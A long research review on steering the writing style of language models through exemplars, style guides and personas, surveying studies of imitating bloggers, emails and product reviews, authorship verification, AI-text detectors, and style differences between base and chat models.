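# Specifying taste in a prompt: examples, style guides and personas

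## What it means to specify taste in a prompt

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. People who use such models for writing, or related models for pictures and web pages, often want a particular voice or look as well as a correct answer, and they usually ask for it in the prompt. The prompt (or context) is everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples and earlier conversation.

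Suppose someone wants a hundred words about a railway station at night, in plain and slightly bleak prose. She could paste in an exemplar, a finished piece of work that shows the style wanted: "One lamp burned at the far end. A man stood under it and counted his coins, then counted them again. The last train had gone." She would then add, "Write about the station like this." She could instead write a style guide, which can be a set of rules ("Short declarative sentences. Concrete nouns. No similes. Name no feelings. End on a fact.") or a description ("spare, dry, unhurried"). Or she could use a persona, an instruction to write or design as a named or described person would, such as "Write as a night porter who has worked here for thirty years and dislikes fine language."

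These requests give the model different information. The example includes features of the style that she has never noticed and could not name, but it also includes a lamp and a man with coins, which she may not want in the output. The rules include only what she managed to put into words. The persona provides almost no detail, so the result depends on what the model already associates with night porters.

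Researchers use longer versions of the same requests. Sawant's *PersonalBench* (2026) describes an experiment on imitating bloggers. In one condition, a model received five posts by the target blogger and an instruction to match their style. In another, a model first read up to ten posts and wrote a profile of the blogger's tone, formality, vocabulary and sentence structure, and the model that wrote the imitation received only that profile. Many prompts combine these methods, so a good result doesn't show which one produced it. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) reproduces one such prompt from earlier work, which tells the model that it is "an emulator", supplies a sample of the author's text, and lists features to watch, from punctuation to idioms.

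### What a prompt changes

A prompt changes which outputs are likely, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so a new conversation starts from the same place. When the change comes from examples, it is called in-context learning, a term that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the 2020 paper on GPT-3. Fine-tuning does change the weights, through further training, in this case on works in the target style.

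A model also has a default style, which it uses when nobody asks for one. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, takes its style from the text before it. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and please raters. Its default style is the one most users know, and any request for a different style has to overcome it.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offered an account of how examples could do this. Documents hang together: a short biography tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that predicts the next word well has to work out, from the words so far, what kind of document it is in. Examples in a prompt set off the same inference. Put "style" where Xie and colleagues have "concept", and the account comes down to one line:

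p(output | prompt) = Σₛ p(output | s) × p(s | prompt)

Here s ranges over all the styles the model could write in. The first factor is the probability of the output in style s, and the second is the probability of style s given the prompt. Examples change the second factor, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the probability of s before the prompt times the probability of the prompt given s.

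A toy example with invented numbers shows how quickly exemplars can shift the odds between styles. Suppose there are only two styles, the default and the target, and the odds start at 99 to 1 for the default. If each exemplar is three times as likely under the target style as under the default, each one triples the odds for the target.

| Exemplars in the prompt | Odds, target to default | Probability of target style |
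|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | 88% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 99 | over 99% |

The probability follows an S-shaped curve. It changes little at first, rises mostly within a few exemplars, and then levels off. A factor of three is also modest for a real passage. If each of 300 words were on average only 2 percent likelier under the target style, a single exemplar would multiply the odds by about 380. The simple picture therefore predicts quick gains from more exemplars, and a model that still writes in its default style after ten long ones is evidence against it. Experiments on imitating everyday writers test this prediction by varying the number of samples.

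Measurements suggest that models learn from examples more slowly than the toy model does. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled prompts with up to 128 yes-or-no answers that fitted a certain personality, and recorded how likely the model became to answer the next question in character. They found the S-shaped curve, but the evidence grew by less than one full step per example, in proportion to the number of examples raised to a power below one. With an exponent of 0.7 (again an invented number), five examples in the toy model would bring the target style to 23 percent instead of 71, and it would take ten to reach 71. Yes-or-no answers are very different from prose style, so the shape of the curve is more useful here than any particular number.

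A better reason for caution is that Xie and colleagues assume the model learned the target concept in training. That may well be true of a famous novelist's style, but it may not be true of the style of someone who has published nothing. If it isn't, no s in the sum is quite right, and more examples would only raise the probability of a similar style. Another reason is that the proof concerns text from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes, and the supporting experiments used small models and synthetic data. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

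Real models also break rules that a Bayesian learner must follow. If such a learner makes up further observations and then reads them back, its forecasts should not change on average, because invented data carry no information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on synthetic data with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found violations, including a steady shift over longer runs. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update stated beliefs, though far less once they can reason at length and run code. It is unclear whether that improvement carries over from stated beliefs about a hypothesis to styles.

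Two faults that users meet, prompt sensitivity and drift, look much like these departures. The order of independently sampled exemplars should not matter to a Bayesian learner, yet it did even in the synthetic experiments of Xie and colleagues. Prompt sensitivity, the wider form of this problem, is how much the output changes when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing its meaning. Drift is the loss of a requested style over a long output or conversation, during which the model's own sentences become part of its input. The Bayesian picture is probably best treated as a source of predictions, not as a description of what happens inside the model.

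### Style, quality and taste

Style here means recurring features such as sentence length, favourite conjunctions and the way paragraphs end, or, in design, the palette and spacing. Stylistic fidelity means only closeness to the target style. Quality is how good the piece is, and it differs from fidelity because a perfect imitation of a dull writer is still dull. Taste is harder to define, but here it means the ability to choose well in cases that no rule or example covers. For example, somebody has to decide whether the man should count his coins a second time, because the rules for the railway station do not settle it.

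This is close to how the philosopher Frank Sibley used the word. His *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) set aside taste as personal liking and kept taste as the ability to notice things. Sibley's *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic* (2001) separates non-aesthetic judgements (the sentences are short) from aesthetic ones (the prose is taut), and both from verdicts, which are purely evaluative (the story is good). A style guide can state non-aesthetic requirements exactly, but people usually write one to get prose that also has certain aesthetic qualities and is good overall.

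Sibley argued in 1959 that no list of non-aesthetic features, however long, is enough to establish that an aesthetic term applies. Aesthetic qualities do depend on features that anyone can point out, as a vase is delicate because of its colour and its curve, but there is no rule for getting from the features to the quality. Four equal sides and four right angles make a square, and even with a loose word like "intelligent" one can list abilities until nobody could reasonably deny that it applies. No such list can establish that something is "delicate", since an object with all the typical features may be insipid instead, and the same patch of colour that makes one picture may ruin another. Features can only rule a term out, as when a painting all in pale pastels cannot be garish. (*Aesthetic Appraisal*, a later reply, accepts that there are no sufficient conditions but argues that talk of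 "negative" conditions encourages a mistake.) Sibley imagines a man without sensitivity who works out rules by careful observation. He would often say the right thing, but he would be guessing, and a small change to the object could make him wrong. If Sibley is right, a written guide can keep out certain faults and improve the odds, but some pieces will follow every line of it and still be lifeless. Adding examples does not fully solve the problem, because on Sibley's account people learn aesthetic terms from examples without being able to draw from them principles for the next case. His argument concerns what would justify a judgement, however, and it leaves open how often a system that has absorbed many examples will get it right in practice.

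### How researchers measure the result

Blind pairwise choice is the most direct test. A reader sees two passages or designs without knowing where either came from and picks one. If the readers have no preference, each side wins half the time. The result depends heavily on whether readers are asked about quality ("which is better?") or fidelity ("which is closer to this author?"). It also depends on who the readers are, and a high win rate against a weak rival is little evidence of how good the winner is. Counting votes also doesn't settle a matter of taste in the philosophical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* explains that Kant considered such judgements subjective, yet thought that anyone who makes one claims it holds for everyone.

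Other measures borrow from the study of disputed authorship. In authorship attribution, a classifier picks the likeliest author from a list of candidates. In authorship verification, it judges whether two texts have the same author. An attribution classifier must always pick someone on the list, so an imitation can be matched to its target only because it resembles the other candidates even less. Verification needs a fair amount of text. Sawant tested a verification model called LUAR on human blog posts, measuring how often it ranked a pair by one author above a pair by two different authors. It did so about 76 percent of the time with single posts and 96 percent of the time with five posts combined.

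Subject matter can distort any of these tests, because two texts about fishing look alike whoever wrote them. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) therefore has the model write from a summary of a real piece by the author, which keeps the subject fixed and lets the style vary. The summary has to be neutral. When Sawant used the blogger's own first sentence as the prompt, with no other information about the author, a judge accepted half of the outputs as possibly by the same person, compared with 22 percent for a neutral summary.

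LUAR computes a style embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's style, so that the similarity of two texts' styles can be measured by comparing their embeddings. In Sawant's data, real posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and posts by different bloggers 0.626. Whatever the prompting method, imitations by the main model reached at most 0.508, and those by a second model, in a smaller test, at most 0.576. Both models' imitations were therefore less similar to their targets than different bloggers' posts were to each other. Yet when LUAR compared only the machine texts, it could separate imitations of one blogger from those of another quite well. The imitations thus carried some of the target's style along with a much stronger signal from the model, and a single similarity score does not separate the two. Sawant worked alone and tested two mid-sized models,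 so the exact values may not hold for larger ones.

AI-text detectors are classifiers that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, often from statistical regularities in word choice. They can help test whether a prompt has removed the marks of the model's default style, but they don't measure how closely the result matches the requested author's style. A text may pass as human and sound nothing like that author, or be flagged as machine-written despite imitating the author closely in every way a reader would notice.

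The cheapest option is to have another model act as judge, but Sawant's results with this approach are discouraging. The judge listed five traits of each blogger's style and checked the outputs for them. Text written from a style profile showed 54 percent of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts showed 43 percent. An imitation should not match an author's style better than the author's own writing does, and Sawant attributes the result to circularity, because a model had extracted the traits in much the same way as a model had extracted the profile. The traits were also unstable. When the judge repeated the extraction for the same blogger, the lists overlapped by only 22 percent on average. When asked directly whether two texts could be by the same person, the judge correctly matched only 30 percent of the pairs that were. Across 1,000 outputs, the correlations between the judge's trait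 scores, the LUAR similarities and a simple comparison of function words (such as "the" and "of") were all below 0.07, so a method that ranked first on one measure could easily rank last on another.

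## Everyday writers: imitation from a few samples

A model imitating a well-known literary author can draw on more than the samples in the prompt. Its training data probably included the author's books, along with reviews and parodies of them, and the name alone may be enough to bring up the style. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) raises this as a weakness of most earlier work, which used literary authors and public figures. Someone who has written only work emails and a few product reviews has produced much less text that a model could have trained on. If the prompt doesn't name her, the model has to learn almost everything about her style from the samples.

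Unknown writers make a cleaner test, though an imperfect one. Researchers use public collections of text, some about twenty years old, so a model may have read some of the same emails or posts in training. But without the writer's name, it has little to connect them with the samples.

### Five samples against none

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Zhengxiang Wang, Nafis Irtiza Tripto and colleagues tested how well six models could imitate the writing of 400 people: 50 news reporters, 150 employees of the energy company Enron, 100 bloggers and 100 users of the forum site Reddit. For each of about 40,000 real texts, they gave a model a summary of the content, a target length and five randomly chosen other texts by the same person, and told it to make the result indistinguishable from that person's own work. Four of the models also wrote from the summary alone, which shows how much of any score is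 not due to imitation.

Wang and colleagues then gave two authorship verifiers each result, together with the real text that had been summarized. They had trained the verifiers on human texts from the same collections, and the verifiers correctly judged 88 to 91 percent of human-written pairs. The table shows the average share of GPT-4o's texts that the verifiers accepted as the work of the person imitated.

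| Genre | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Emails | 85.0% | 96.2% |
| Forum posts | 56.7% | 63.7% |
| Blogs | 8.2% | 19.4% |

The other models followed much the same pattern. With five samples, all six reached 95 to 97 percent for news and 17 to 21 percent for blogs.

GPT-4o passed for the news reporters 93 percent of the time without seeing any samples of their writing. It can hardly have been imitating them, so the verifiers must have accepted its texts for some other reason, most likely the shared content and the conventions of news writing. Adding five samples raised the rate by 2 points for news, 7 for forum posts and 11 each for emails and blogs. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate people in structured genres such as news and email but struggle in informal ones. Their baseline supports a narrower claim, that five samples help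 somewhat in every genre and that the genres differ mainly in how readily the verifiers accept text written without samples.

Samples had a larger effect on attribution. With samples, the classifier placed the right person among its top five candidates for 60 percent of GPT-4o's emails, up from 29 percent without them, and for 39 percent of its blog posts, up from 17 percent. Guessing would give about 3 percent for the emails and 5 percent for the blogs. Even the texts written without samples did far better than that, which Wang and colleagues put down to the subjects each person keeps returning to. Part of the gain from samples could also come from subject matter, since five emails show whom someone deals with and what she calls her projects as well as how she writes.

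Wang and colleagues also compared the texts on explicit features, such as sentence patterns and types of word. Texts written with samples were significantly closer to the target writer's habits than texts written without them, and the writer's own texts were closest. How far the samples shift the style remains an open question.

GPTZero, an AI-text detector, labelled over 99 percent of the real texts as human, but few of the imitations. Without samples, fewer than 2 percent of the texts by GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash passed as human in any genre. With five samples, GPT-4o stayed below 1 percent except in emails, where it reached 17 percent. Gemini reached 19 to 21 percent for news, forum posts and blogs, and 54 percent for emails.

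Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero may be tuned to catch GPT models, and they warn against reading the gap as a difference in skill. GPTZero showed no such bias in a later test, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), where it caught all 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and flagged none of 200 human ones. But those models were only continuing a few given words, not imitating a writer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were also almost equally easy to catch until they received samples, so the gap may come more from how each model uses the samples than from the detector.

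### The same emails, the opposite result

Zeng and Nini also used Enron emails and GPT-4o, and their imitations mostly failed. They had GPT-4o rewrite one employee's text in the style of other employees, with samples of the target's emails in the prompt. The imitations therefore all had the same content, none of it from the person imitated. They did the same with text messages and tweets, then tested all the imitations with six established verification methods, including LUAR, the model behind Sawant's similarity scores. The methods rejected most of the imitations in all three genres, least firmly for emails and most firmly for tweets. LUAR even rejected GPT-4o's imitations of Enron employees more reliably than it rejected real emails by somebody else.

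The same model passed with the same kind of email in one experiment and failed in the other. Zeng and Nini object that Wang and colleagues made their own verifiers, when forensic linguists have validated others. The content of the texts probably explains the different results at least as much. Wang and colleagues compared each imitation with a real text about the same things, which would explain why emails written without any samples passed 85 percent of the time.

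Verifiers are prone to this mistake because they learn from pairs of texts by the same person and pairs by different people. People tend to write about the same few subjects, so a verifier can do well by recognising the subject. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, made representations less dependent on content by training on texts from the same conversation, where subject is little help. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* illustrates the trade-off between ignoring content and finding authors. LUAR scores 77.6 out of 100 at finding other texts by the same author, but only 0.106 on a test of whether a model ignores content. A model trained with control for conversation scores 0.323 on the content test, but only 45.9 at finding authors.

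*Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) describes another remedy, which is to mask the content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and leave the function words and sentence structure in place. Zeng and Nini masked content words for the three of their methods that don't use neural networks. Those methods also rejected most imitations, so it's hard to attribute their result to subject matter.

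They also tried four kinds of prompt. The simplest was a single sentence asking for a rewrite that resembled the samples. In another, GPT-4o first wrote its own checklist of the target writer's habits and then followed it. A third told GPT-4o to act as a specialist in mimicry and pay attention to punctuation, phrasal verbs, rare words and occasional errors. The most elaborate had it propose three plans, vote on them, write five drafts of the winning plan and vote again. None of the four was consistently best, and the elaborate ones did not reliably beat the single sentence.

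GPT-4o's imitations used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was imitating and compressed less well, which means they contained less repetition. Ordinary writers repeat the same words and phrases, and a verifier can recognise them by that repetition. Zeng and Nini suggest that some of their verifiers may have worked as AI-text detectors, rejecting texts because they looked machine-made rather than because they lacked the target's habits. If so, we can't infer from a rejection how much of the target's style the imitation captured.

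### More samples, or better ones

Adding samples beyond the first two made little difference when Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They gave each model two, four, six, eight or ten texts by the same person, with each larger set containing the smaller one. Results for verification, attribution, explicit features and detection all stayed roughly flat. The toy calculation earlier in this report also predicts a curve that levels off after a few exemplars, but at the target style, whereas most of the blog posts here still failed.

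Ten short texts may not contain much more information about a style than two. There is also some evidence that prompting leaves information unused. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, write titles for researchers' papers. It scored 0.461 for word overlap with the real title after fine-tuning on a researcher's earlier titles, compared with 0.372 when it had five examples in its prompt. This is weak evidence about prose style, because titles are very short and depend heavily on the paper's subject.

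Wang and colleagues also changed which five samples the models received. Each cell in the table shows the percentage that the verifiers accepted, followed by the percentage that GPTZero labelled human, both averaged over the three models.

| Genre | Random samples | Same topic | Similar length | Random samples plus real opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96.4 / 8.5 | 92.0 / 10.3 | 96.8 / 5.7 | 95.5 / 15.5 |
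| Emails | 95.4 / 36.8 | 81.3 / 39.7 | 95.9 / 23.7 | 90.6 / 46.5 |
| Forum posts | 68.1 / 10.9 | 53.1 / 12.6 | 70.1 / 51.5 | 72.8 / 22.1 |
| Blogs | 19.4 / 9.0 | 10.3 / 8.6 | 20.7 / 27.5 | 15.0 / 21.7 |

Samples on the same topic as the text to be written made verification worse in every genre. They also roughly halved attribution rates outside news, from 69 to 36 percent for emails, 35 to 17 percent for forum posts and 44 to 22 percent for blogs. The rates for forum posts and blogs were then about the same as with no samples. This is surprising, since a system that looks up a user's most relevant past writing would choose these samples.

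Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow set of samples has too little stylistic variety for a model to pick out what belongs to the author. This is plausible, since a feature that recurs in five emails about invoices may just be how people write about invoices, and varying the subjects would make the writer's own habits easier to identify. But they did not test the explanation, and the match on explicit features hardly changed (from 72 to 70 percent for emails, for instance), which is odd if the models had failed to pick up the author's style.

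Using samples similar in length to the target text had mixed effects. GPTZero classified 51.5 percent of the resulting forum posts as human-written, up from 10.9 percent, and three times as many blog posts as before, but fewer news articles and emails. Authorship verification and attribution improved slightly at best, and the match on explicit features fell in all four genres.

For the last column, the models also received the opening of the real text, up to fifty words or a fifth of its length, and had to continue it. Wang and colleagues scored only the continuation. Adding the opening was the only change that got more text past GPTZero in every genre, by 7 to 13 points. They call it the strongest boost to human-likeness, although their figures show that samples of similar length did more for forum posts and blogs. Verification fell for emails and blogs and rose only for forum posts, and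 attribution fell for every genre except forum posts. A real opening seems to make a model write less in its default style, but not much more like the person who wrote the opening.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the copied sentences

The models in those experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six later models on Amazon product reviews, using the versions available in December 2025 and January 2026. Thompson and Ishihara (2025), in *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime*, had already tested how well ChatGPT could imitate 50 Amazon reviewers. According to Zeng and Nini, it fell back on its own hyperbolic vocabulary.

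Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 people whose reviews were most alike in style from 2,144 people with at least six reviews each. Each prompt contained three reviews by one person, totaling about 2,100 words, and a request for a new review of 600 to 900 words. The new product came from a category that none of the three samples covered, so a model couldn't score well just by staying on the same subject. In the simple prompt, they asked the model to learn the style and write. In the detailed prompt, they listed sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and prohibited copying sentences or phrases from the samples. Each model wrote 400 reviews.

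To decide what counts as a successful imitation, Gupta and Ishihara measured how much reviews differ in style. They used LUAR to turn each review into a style embedding and calculated the cosine distance between pairs, which is zero when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The average distance was 0.1967 between two reviews by the same person and 0.3713 between two by different people. A threshold of 0.2648 separated the two groups best, so an imitation succeeds if its distance from the samples is below 0.2648.

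Real reviews by the chosen 100 people all pass this test because Gupta and Ishihara excluded anyone with two reviews further apart than the threshold. Excluding these people also favours the models, since a consistent style should be easier to copy.

| Model | Distance, simple prompt | Distance, detailed prompt | Successes overall | Sentences copied exactly (simple / detailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
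| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.3052 | 0.2955 | 32.5% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3845 | 0.3695 | 2.5% | 11 / 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4484 | 0.4495 | 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.4661 | 0.4505 | 0% | 13 / 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.4874 | 0.4797 | 0% | 34 / 47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.4470 | 0.5323 | 1.5% | 38 / 2 |

Detailed instructions made little difference for five of the six models, changing the average distance by less than 0.02, but Grok did much worse with them. The published table of means appears to contain an error. It ranks GPT-5.2 Pro third with an overall distance of 0.4350, but the model's averages for the two prompts have a mean of 0.4583, which would put it fourth, behind GPT-5.2. The overall figure is probably the wrong one, because the difference listed between the two prompts matches their separate averages. This doesn't affect the main conclusion, since neither model had a single success.

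Every model except Gemini had an average distance over the two prompts greater than 0.3713, the typical distance between two strangers. A random reviewer who wasn't trying to imitate anyone would have come about as close as Claude and closer than the other four models. Sawant found the same thing with bloggers.

Gemini seems to be the exception, with about a third of its reviews passing. Gupta and Ishihara then checked how much of each review came straight from the samples. For a human baseline, they split each person's six reviews into two sets of three and found 58 identical sentences between the sets across all 100 people. Gemini's reviews shared 743 sentences with their samples under the simple prompt and 690 under the detailed one, or three to four per review if the counts cover all 200 reviews for each prompt. Many other sentences differed from the original by only a noun. One reviewer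 had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers".

To measure this kind of reuse, Gupta and Ishihara divided the number of three-word sequences that two sentences shared by the number that appeared in either one. This gives 1 for identical sentences and 0.5 for the pair about Fitbit. They averaged the highest values for each person. Gemini scored above 0.9 with both prompts, compared with 0.33 for the reviewers' own two sets. The rule against copying barely helped. Under the detailed prompt, exact copies fell slightly but near-copies increased. The success rate also rose, from 29 to 36 percent.

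This removes most of the reason for ranking Gemini first. Embeddings don't distinguish a sentence that imitates a writer from one copied from her, so a review assembled partly from her sentences will be close to her other reviews. Gupta and Ishihara consider Claude's second place a better sign of real imitation, though its success rate was only 2.5 percent. They didn't recalculate Gemini's distances without the copied sentences, so some of its closeness may still come from real imitation.

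Copying might also explain the detector gap in the earlier experiment. If Gemini 2.0 Flash reused human sentences from its samples, GPTZero would rate its texts as more human than GPT-4o's. This is only a guess, because Wang and colleagues did not check for overlap with the samples, but any test with examples in the prompt needs such a check.

However, some repetition is part of a style. The 58 shared sentences are things people say in review after review, and most of the models reused fewer phrases than the reviewers did. That agrees with what Zeng and Nini found about vocabulary. Banning all copied phrases may therefore remove something an imitation needs. Under the detailed prompt, Grok's exact copies dropped from 38 to 2 and its distance from the targets grew, although GPT-5.2 Pro's copies also dropped and its distance shrank a little. A better rule, which none of these experiments tried,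 might allow a writer's recurring expressions and prohibit copying sentences that occur only once in the samples.

For five of the six models, imitations were significantly closer to a person's samples when that person's reviews were more consistent with one another. The correlation was strongest for Gemini (0.66) and not significant for DeepSeek. An unusual style was neither easier nor harder to imitate than a common one. Consistency's effect may be partly geometrical, because a scattered set of points is on average further from any other point than a tight set with the same centre. Still, together with the result on topics, the effect suggests that good samples vary in subject and are consistent in style, though no one has yet compared such a set directly with a random one.

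A simple classifier that used only words and word pairs also identified the source of a review, whether one of the six models or a human, with 87 percent accuracy. Its most useful features were contractions such as "I've" and "don't". Several of these appear twice in the published list, most likely because the program treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. If so, some of the accuracy comes from typography, which a user could correct with search and replace and which few people would consider part of a writer's voice.

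### What readers would notice

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Gupta and Ishihara asked human readers to judge the imitations, and Wang and colleagues list the lack of a large human evaluation among their limitations. Software can pick up regularities that people don't see. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues compared 100 public comments written by people in Japanese with 350 by seven language models. Statistical analysis of style identified the machine texts, but readers had trouble doing so. An imitation that every verifier rejects might therefore still convince the person who receives it.

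Writers themselves may also be easy to satisfy. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people felt that machine text they had edited captured their own style, though it still measured closer to the machine's.

A murder case that Zeng and Nini describe shows how far the two kinds of judge can differ. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie while they were travelling, then wrote to her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but the forensic linguists on the case could tell that he put them in different places in the sentence than she had.

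## The same opening given to base models and chat models

The failed imitations of bloggers and reviewers have at least two possible causes. A handful of samples may contain too little information about a writer, or they may contain enough, but the training that turned a base model into a chat model has made it hard to get anything but the default style. The experiments in *Catch Me If You Can?*, and those by Zeng and Nini and by Gupta and Ishihara, used only chat models, so they can't distinguish between these causes. A better comparison gives the same human text to a base model and to the chat model made from it. Both started from the same training data, so if they continue the text differently, the cause is either the later training or the way each one receives the request.

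### Twelve thousand openings

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts. The texts came from six genres: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. The team gave the first passage to six models, asked each for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the results with the second passage, the human writer's own continuation. Four of the models were the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, for which the team had no base version. The team removed refusals and unusable answers, which left 8,290 texts with a continuation from every model.

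These conditions favor an exemplar because the sample is by the right writer, in the right genre and on the right subject, and is long enough to show some of the writer's habits.

The team then counted 66 features of grammar and vocabulary that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to describe how kinds of English differ. The table gives GPT-4o's rates for five of them.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to the human writers |
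|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Smiling, she closed the door" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he lied was obvious" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "salt and pepper" | 1.9 times |
| Passive with no agent | "the window was broken" | about half |

Like GPT-4o, the chat versions of Llama 3 used the first four features more often than people did. The base versions used them at rates much closer to human rates. Reinhart and colleagues describe the chat models' style as dense and noun-heavy, and it appeared even when the opening was informal speech or writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar pattern in essays, with language models using half as many pronouns and 14 percent more nouns than people.

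Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times. "Tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its continuations, whatever the genre. The words the base models overused most were mostly accidents. The small base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one continuation repeated the name 308 times.

Model size made little difference to these results. The large Llama matched the style of the opening no better than the small one, so poor comprehension of the opening probably isn't why chat models missed its style.

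The base models' good results are averages over thousands of texts, so a model could match them by writing ordinary human prose after every opening, without picking up any author's personal habits. A random forest, a classifier that can use combinations of features, could typically distinguish a given model's texts from human ones with 93 to 98 percent accuracy, though its accuracy was somewhat lower for the base models. A simpler classifier that only added up the features reached about 75 percent on the base models. So the base models used each feature at close to human rates but combined the features in ways that people don't.

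*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) sensibly corrects such comparisons by dividing the average difference between model and human passages by a measure of how much two consecutive human passages normally differ. It also counts continuations as a failure if they vary much less than human ones, even if their average is right.

### Newer pairs of models

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. Each base model and its chat version continued the same human-written openings, and the team kept only continuations within 20 percent of the original text's length. Pangram, the most accurate of the AI-text detectors they tried, flagged 98.5 percent of the chat models' continuations and 9.2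 percent of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5 percent of the chat models' continuations and 2.9 percent of the base models'.

These figures change how to read the detector results in the previous section. Machines wrote all of these texts, yet GPTZero classified nearly everything by the base models as human. It seems to recognise mostly the chat style, so an imitation that GPTZero catches has probably kept some of that style.

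Anand and colleagues also measured how much of each text consists of wording that people have used before. For every word in a text, they found the longest run of words beginning there that also occurs in a large collection of writing from before 2023, and then averaged the lengths:

ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

Here N is the number of words and ℓᵢ is the length of the run that starts at word i. Human continuations scored highest in all five genres, followed by base models and then chat models. This agrees with Zeng and Nini's finding that GPT-4o repeats itself less than the people it imitates. However, some of the human passages may be in the collection, which would raise the human score. A base model that had memorised a passage would also score higher.

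The team discarded degenerate outputs from the base models and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 help choose among the rest. They did this to make the test harder for their own hypothesis, but someone who switches to a base model would see the rejected outputs too. The two kinds of model also received the opening in different prompt formats, which may account for part of the gap.

Later training doesn't affect every model family equally. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares how surprising a professional's continuation is to a model with how surprising the model's own continuation is. Instruction tuning significantly widened the gap in 18 to 20 of 22 combinations of model family and dataset, depending on the measure. With writing from the *New Yorker*, the gap in average surprise grew from 2.18 to 3.02 for OLMo 2 7B but fell from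 2.17 to 2.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gap was already large in the base models, so later training can't explain all of it.

Chat training doesn't always add stylistic habits. In a small test with ten essay topics in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and the chat version used none in about 9,000. Headings, bullets and other formatting marks fell from 28 to 5. A model's default style depends on what its developer's training rewarded.

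Outsiders can test only the chat versions of the leading commercial models. When Gupta and Ishihara plotted six models' imitations of product reviewers, each model's reviews formed a separate cluster. Each model evidently kept its own style even when given samples from 100 different writers, but without the base versions nobody can tell at which stage of training it acquired that style.

### Why continuation can score 99.9 percent

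One experiment appears to contradict this. Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, report that chat models can match an author's style almost perfectly if they continue the author's own text. They used student-style essays from the site IvyPanda and four kinds of prompt. In the zero-shot prompt, the model received only a statistical profile of the author (counts of sentence structures, punctuation ratios and common word pairs) and wrote on any topic. In the one-shot prompt it received the author's longest paragraph, and in the few-shot prompt the two longest, with an instruction to write about something else. In the continuation prompt, it received the first half of an essay and wrote the second half. The table shows how often an authorship verifier accepted the result as the author's.

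| Model | Profile only | One paragraph | Two paragraphs | First half of essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0% | 74.0% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 78.2% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 67.6% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.3% | 94.7% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.1% | 89.9% | 96.6% | 96.9% |

(Jemama and Kumar write that four of the five models reached 99.9 percent by continuing, but their own table shows three.)

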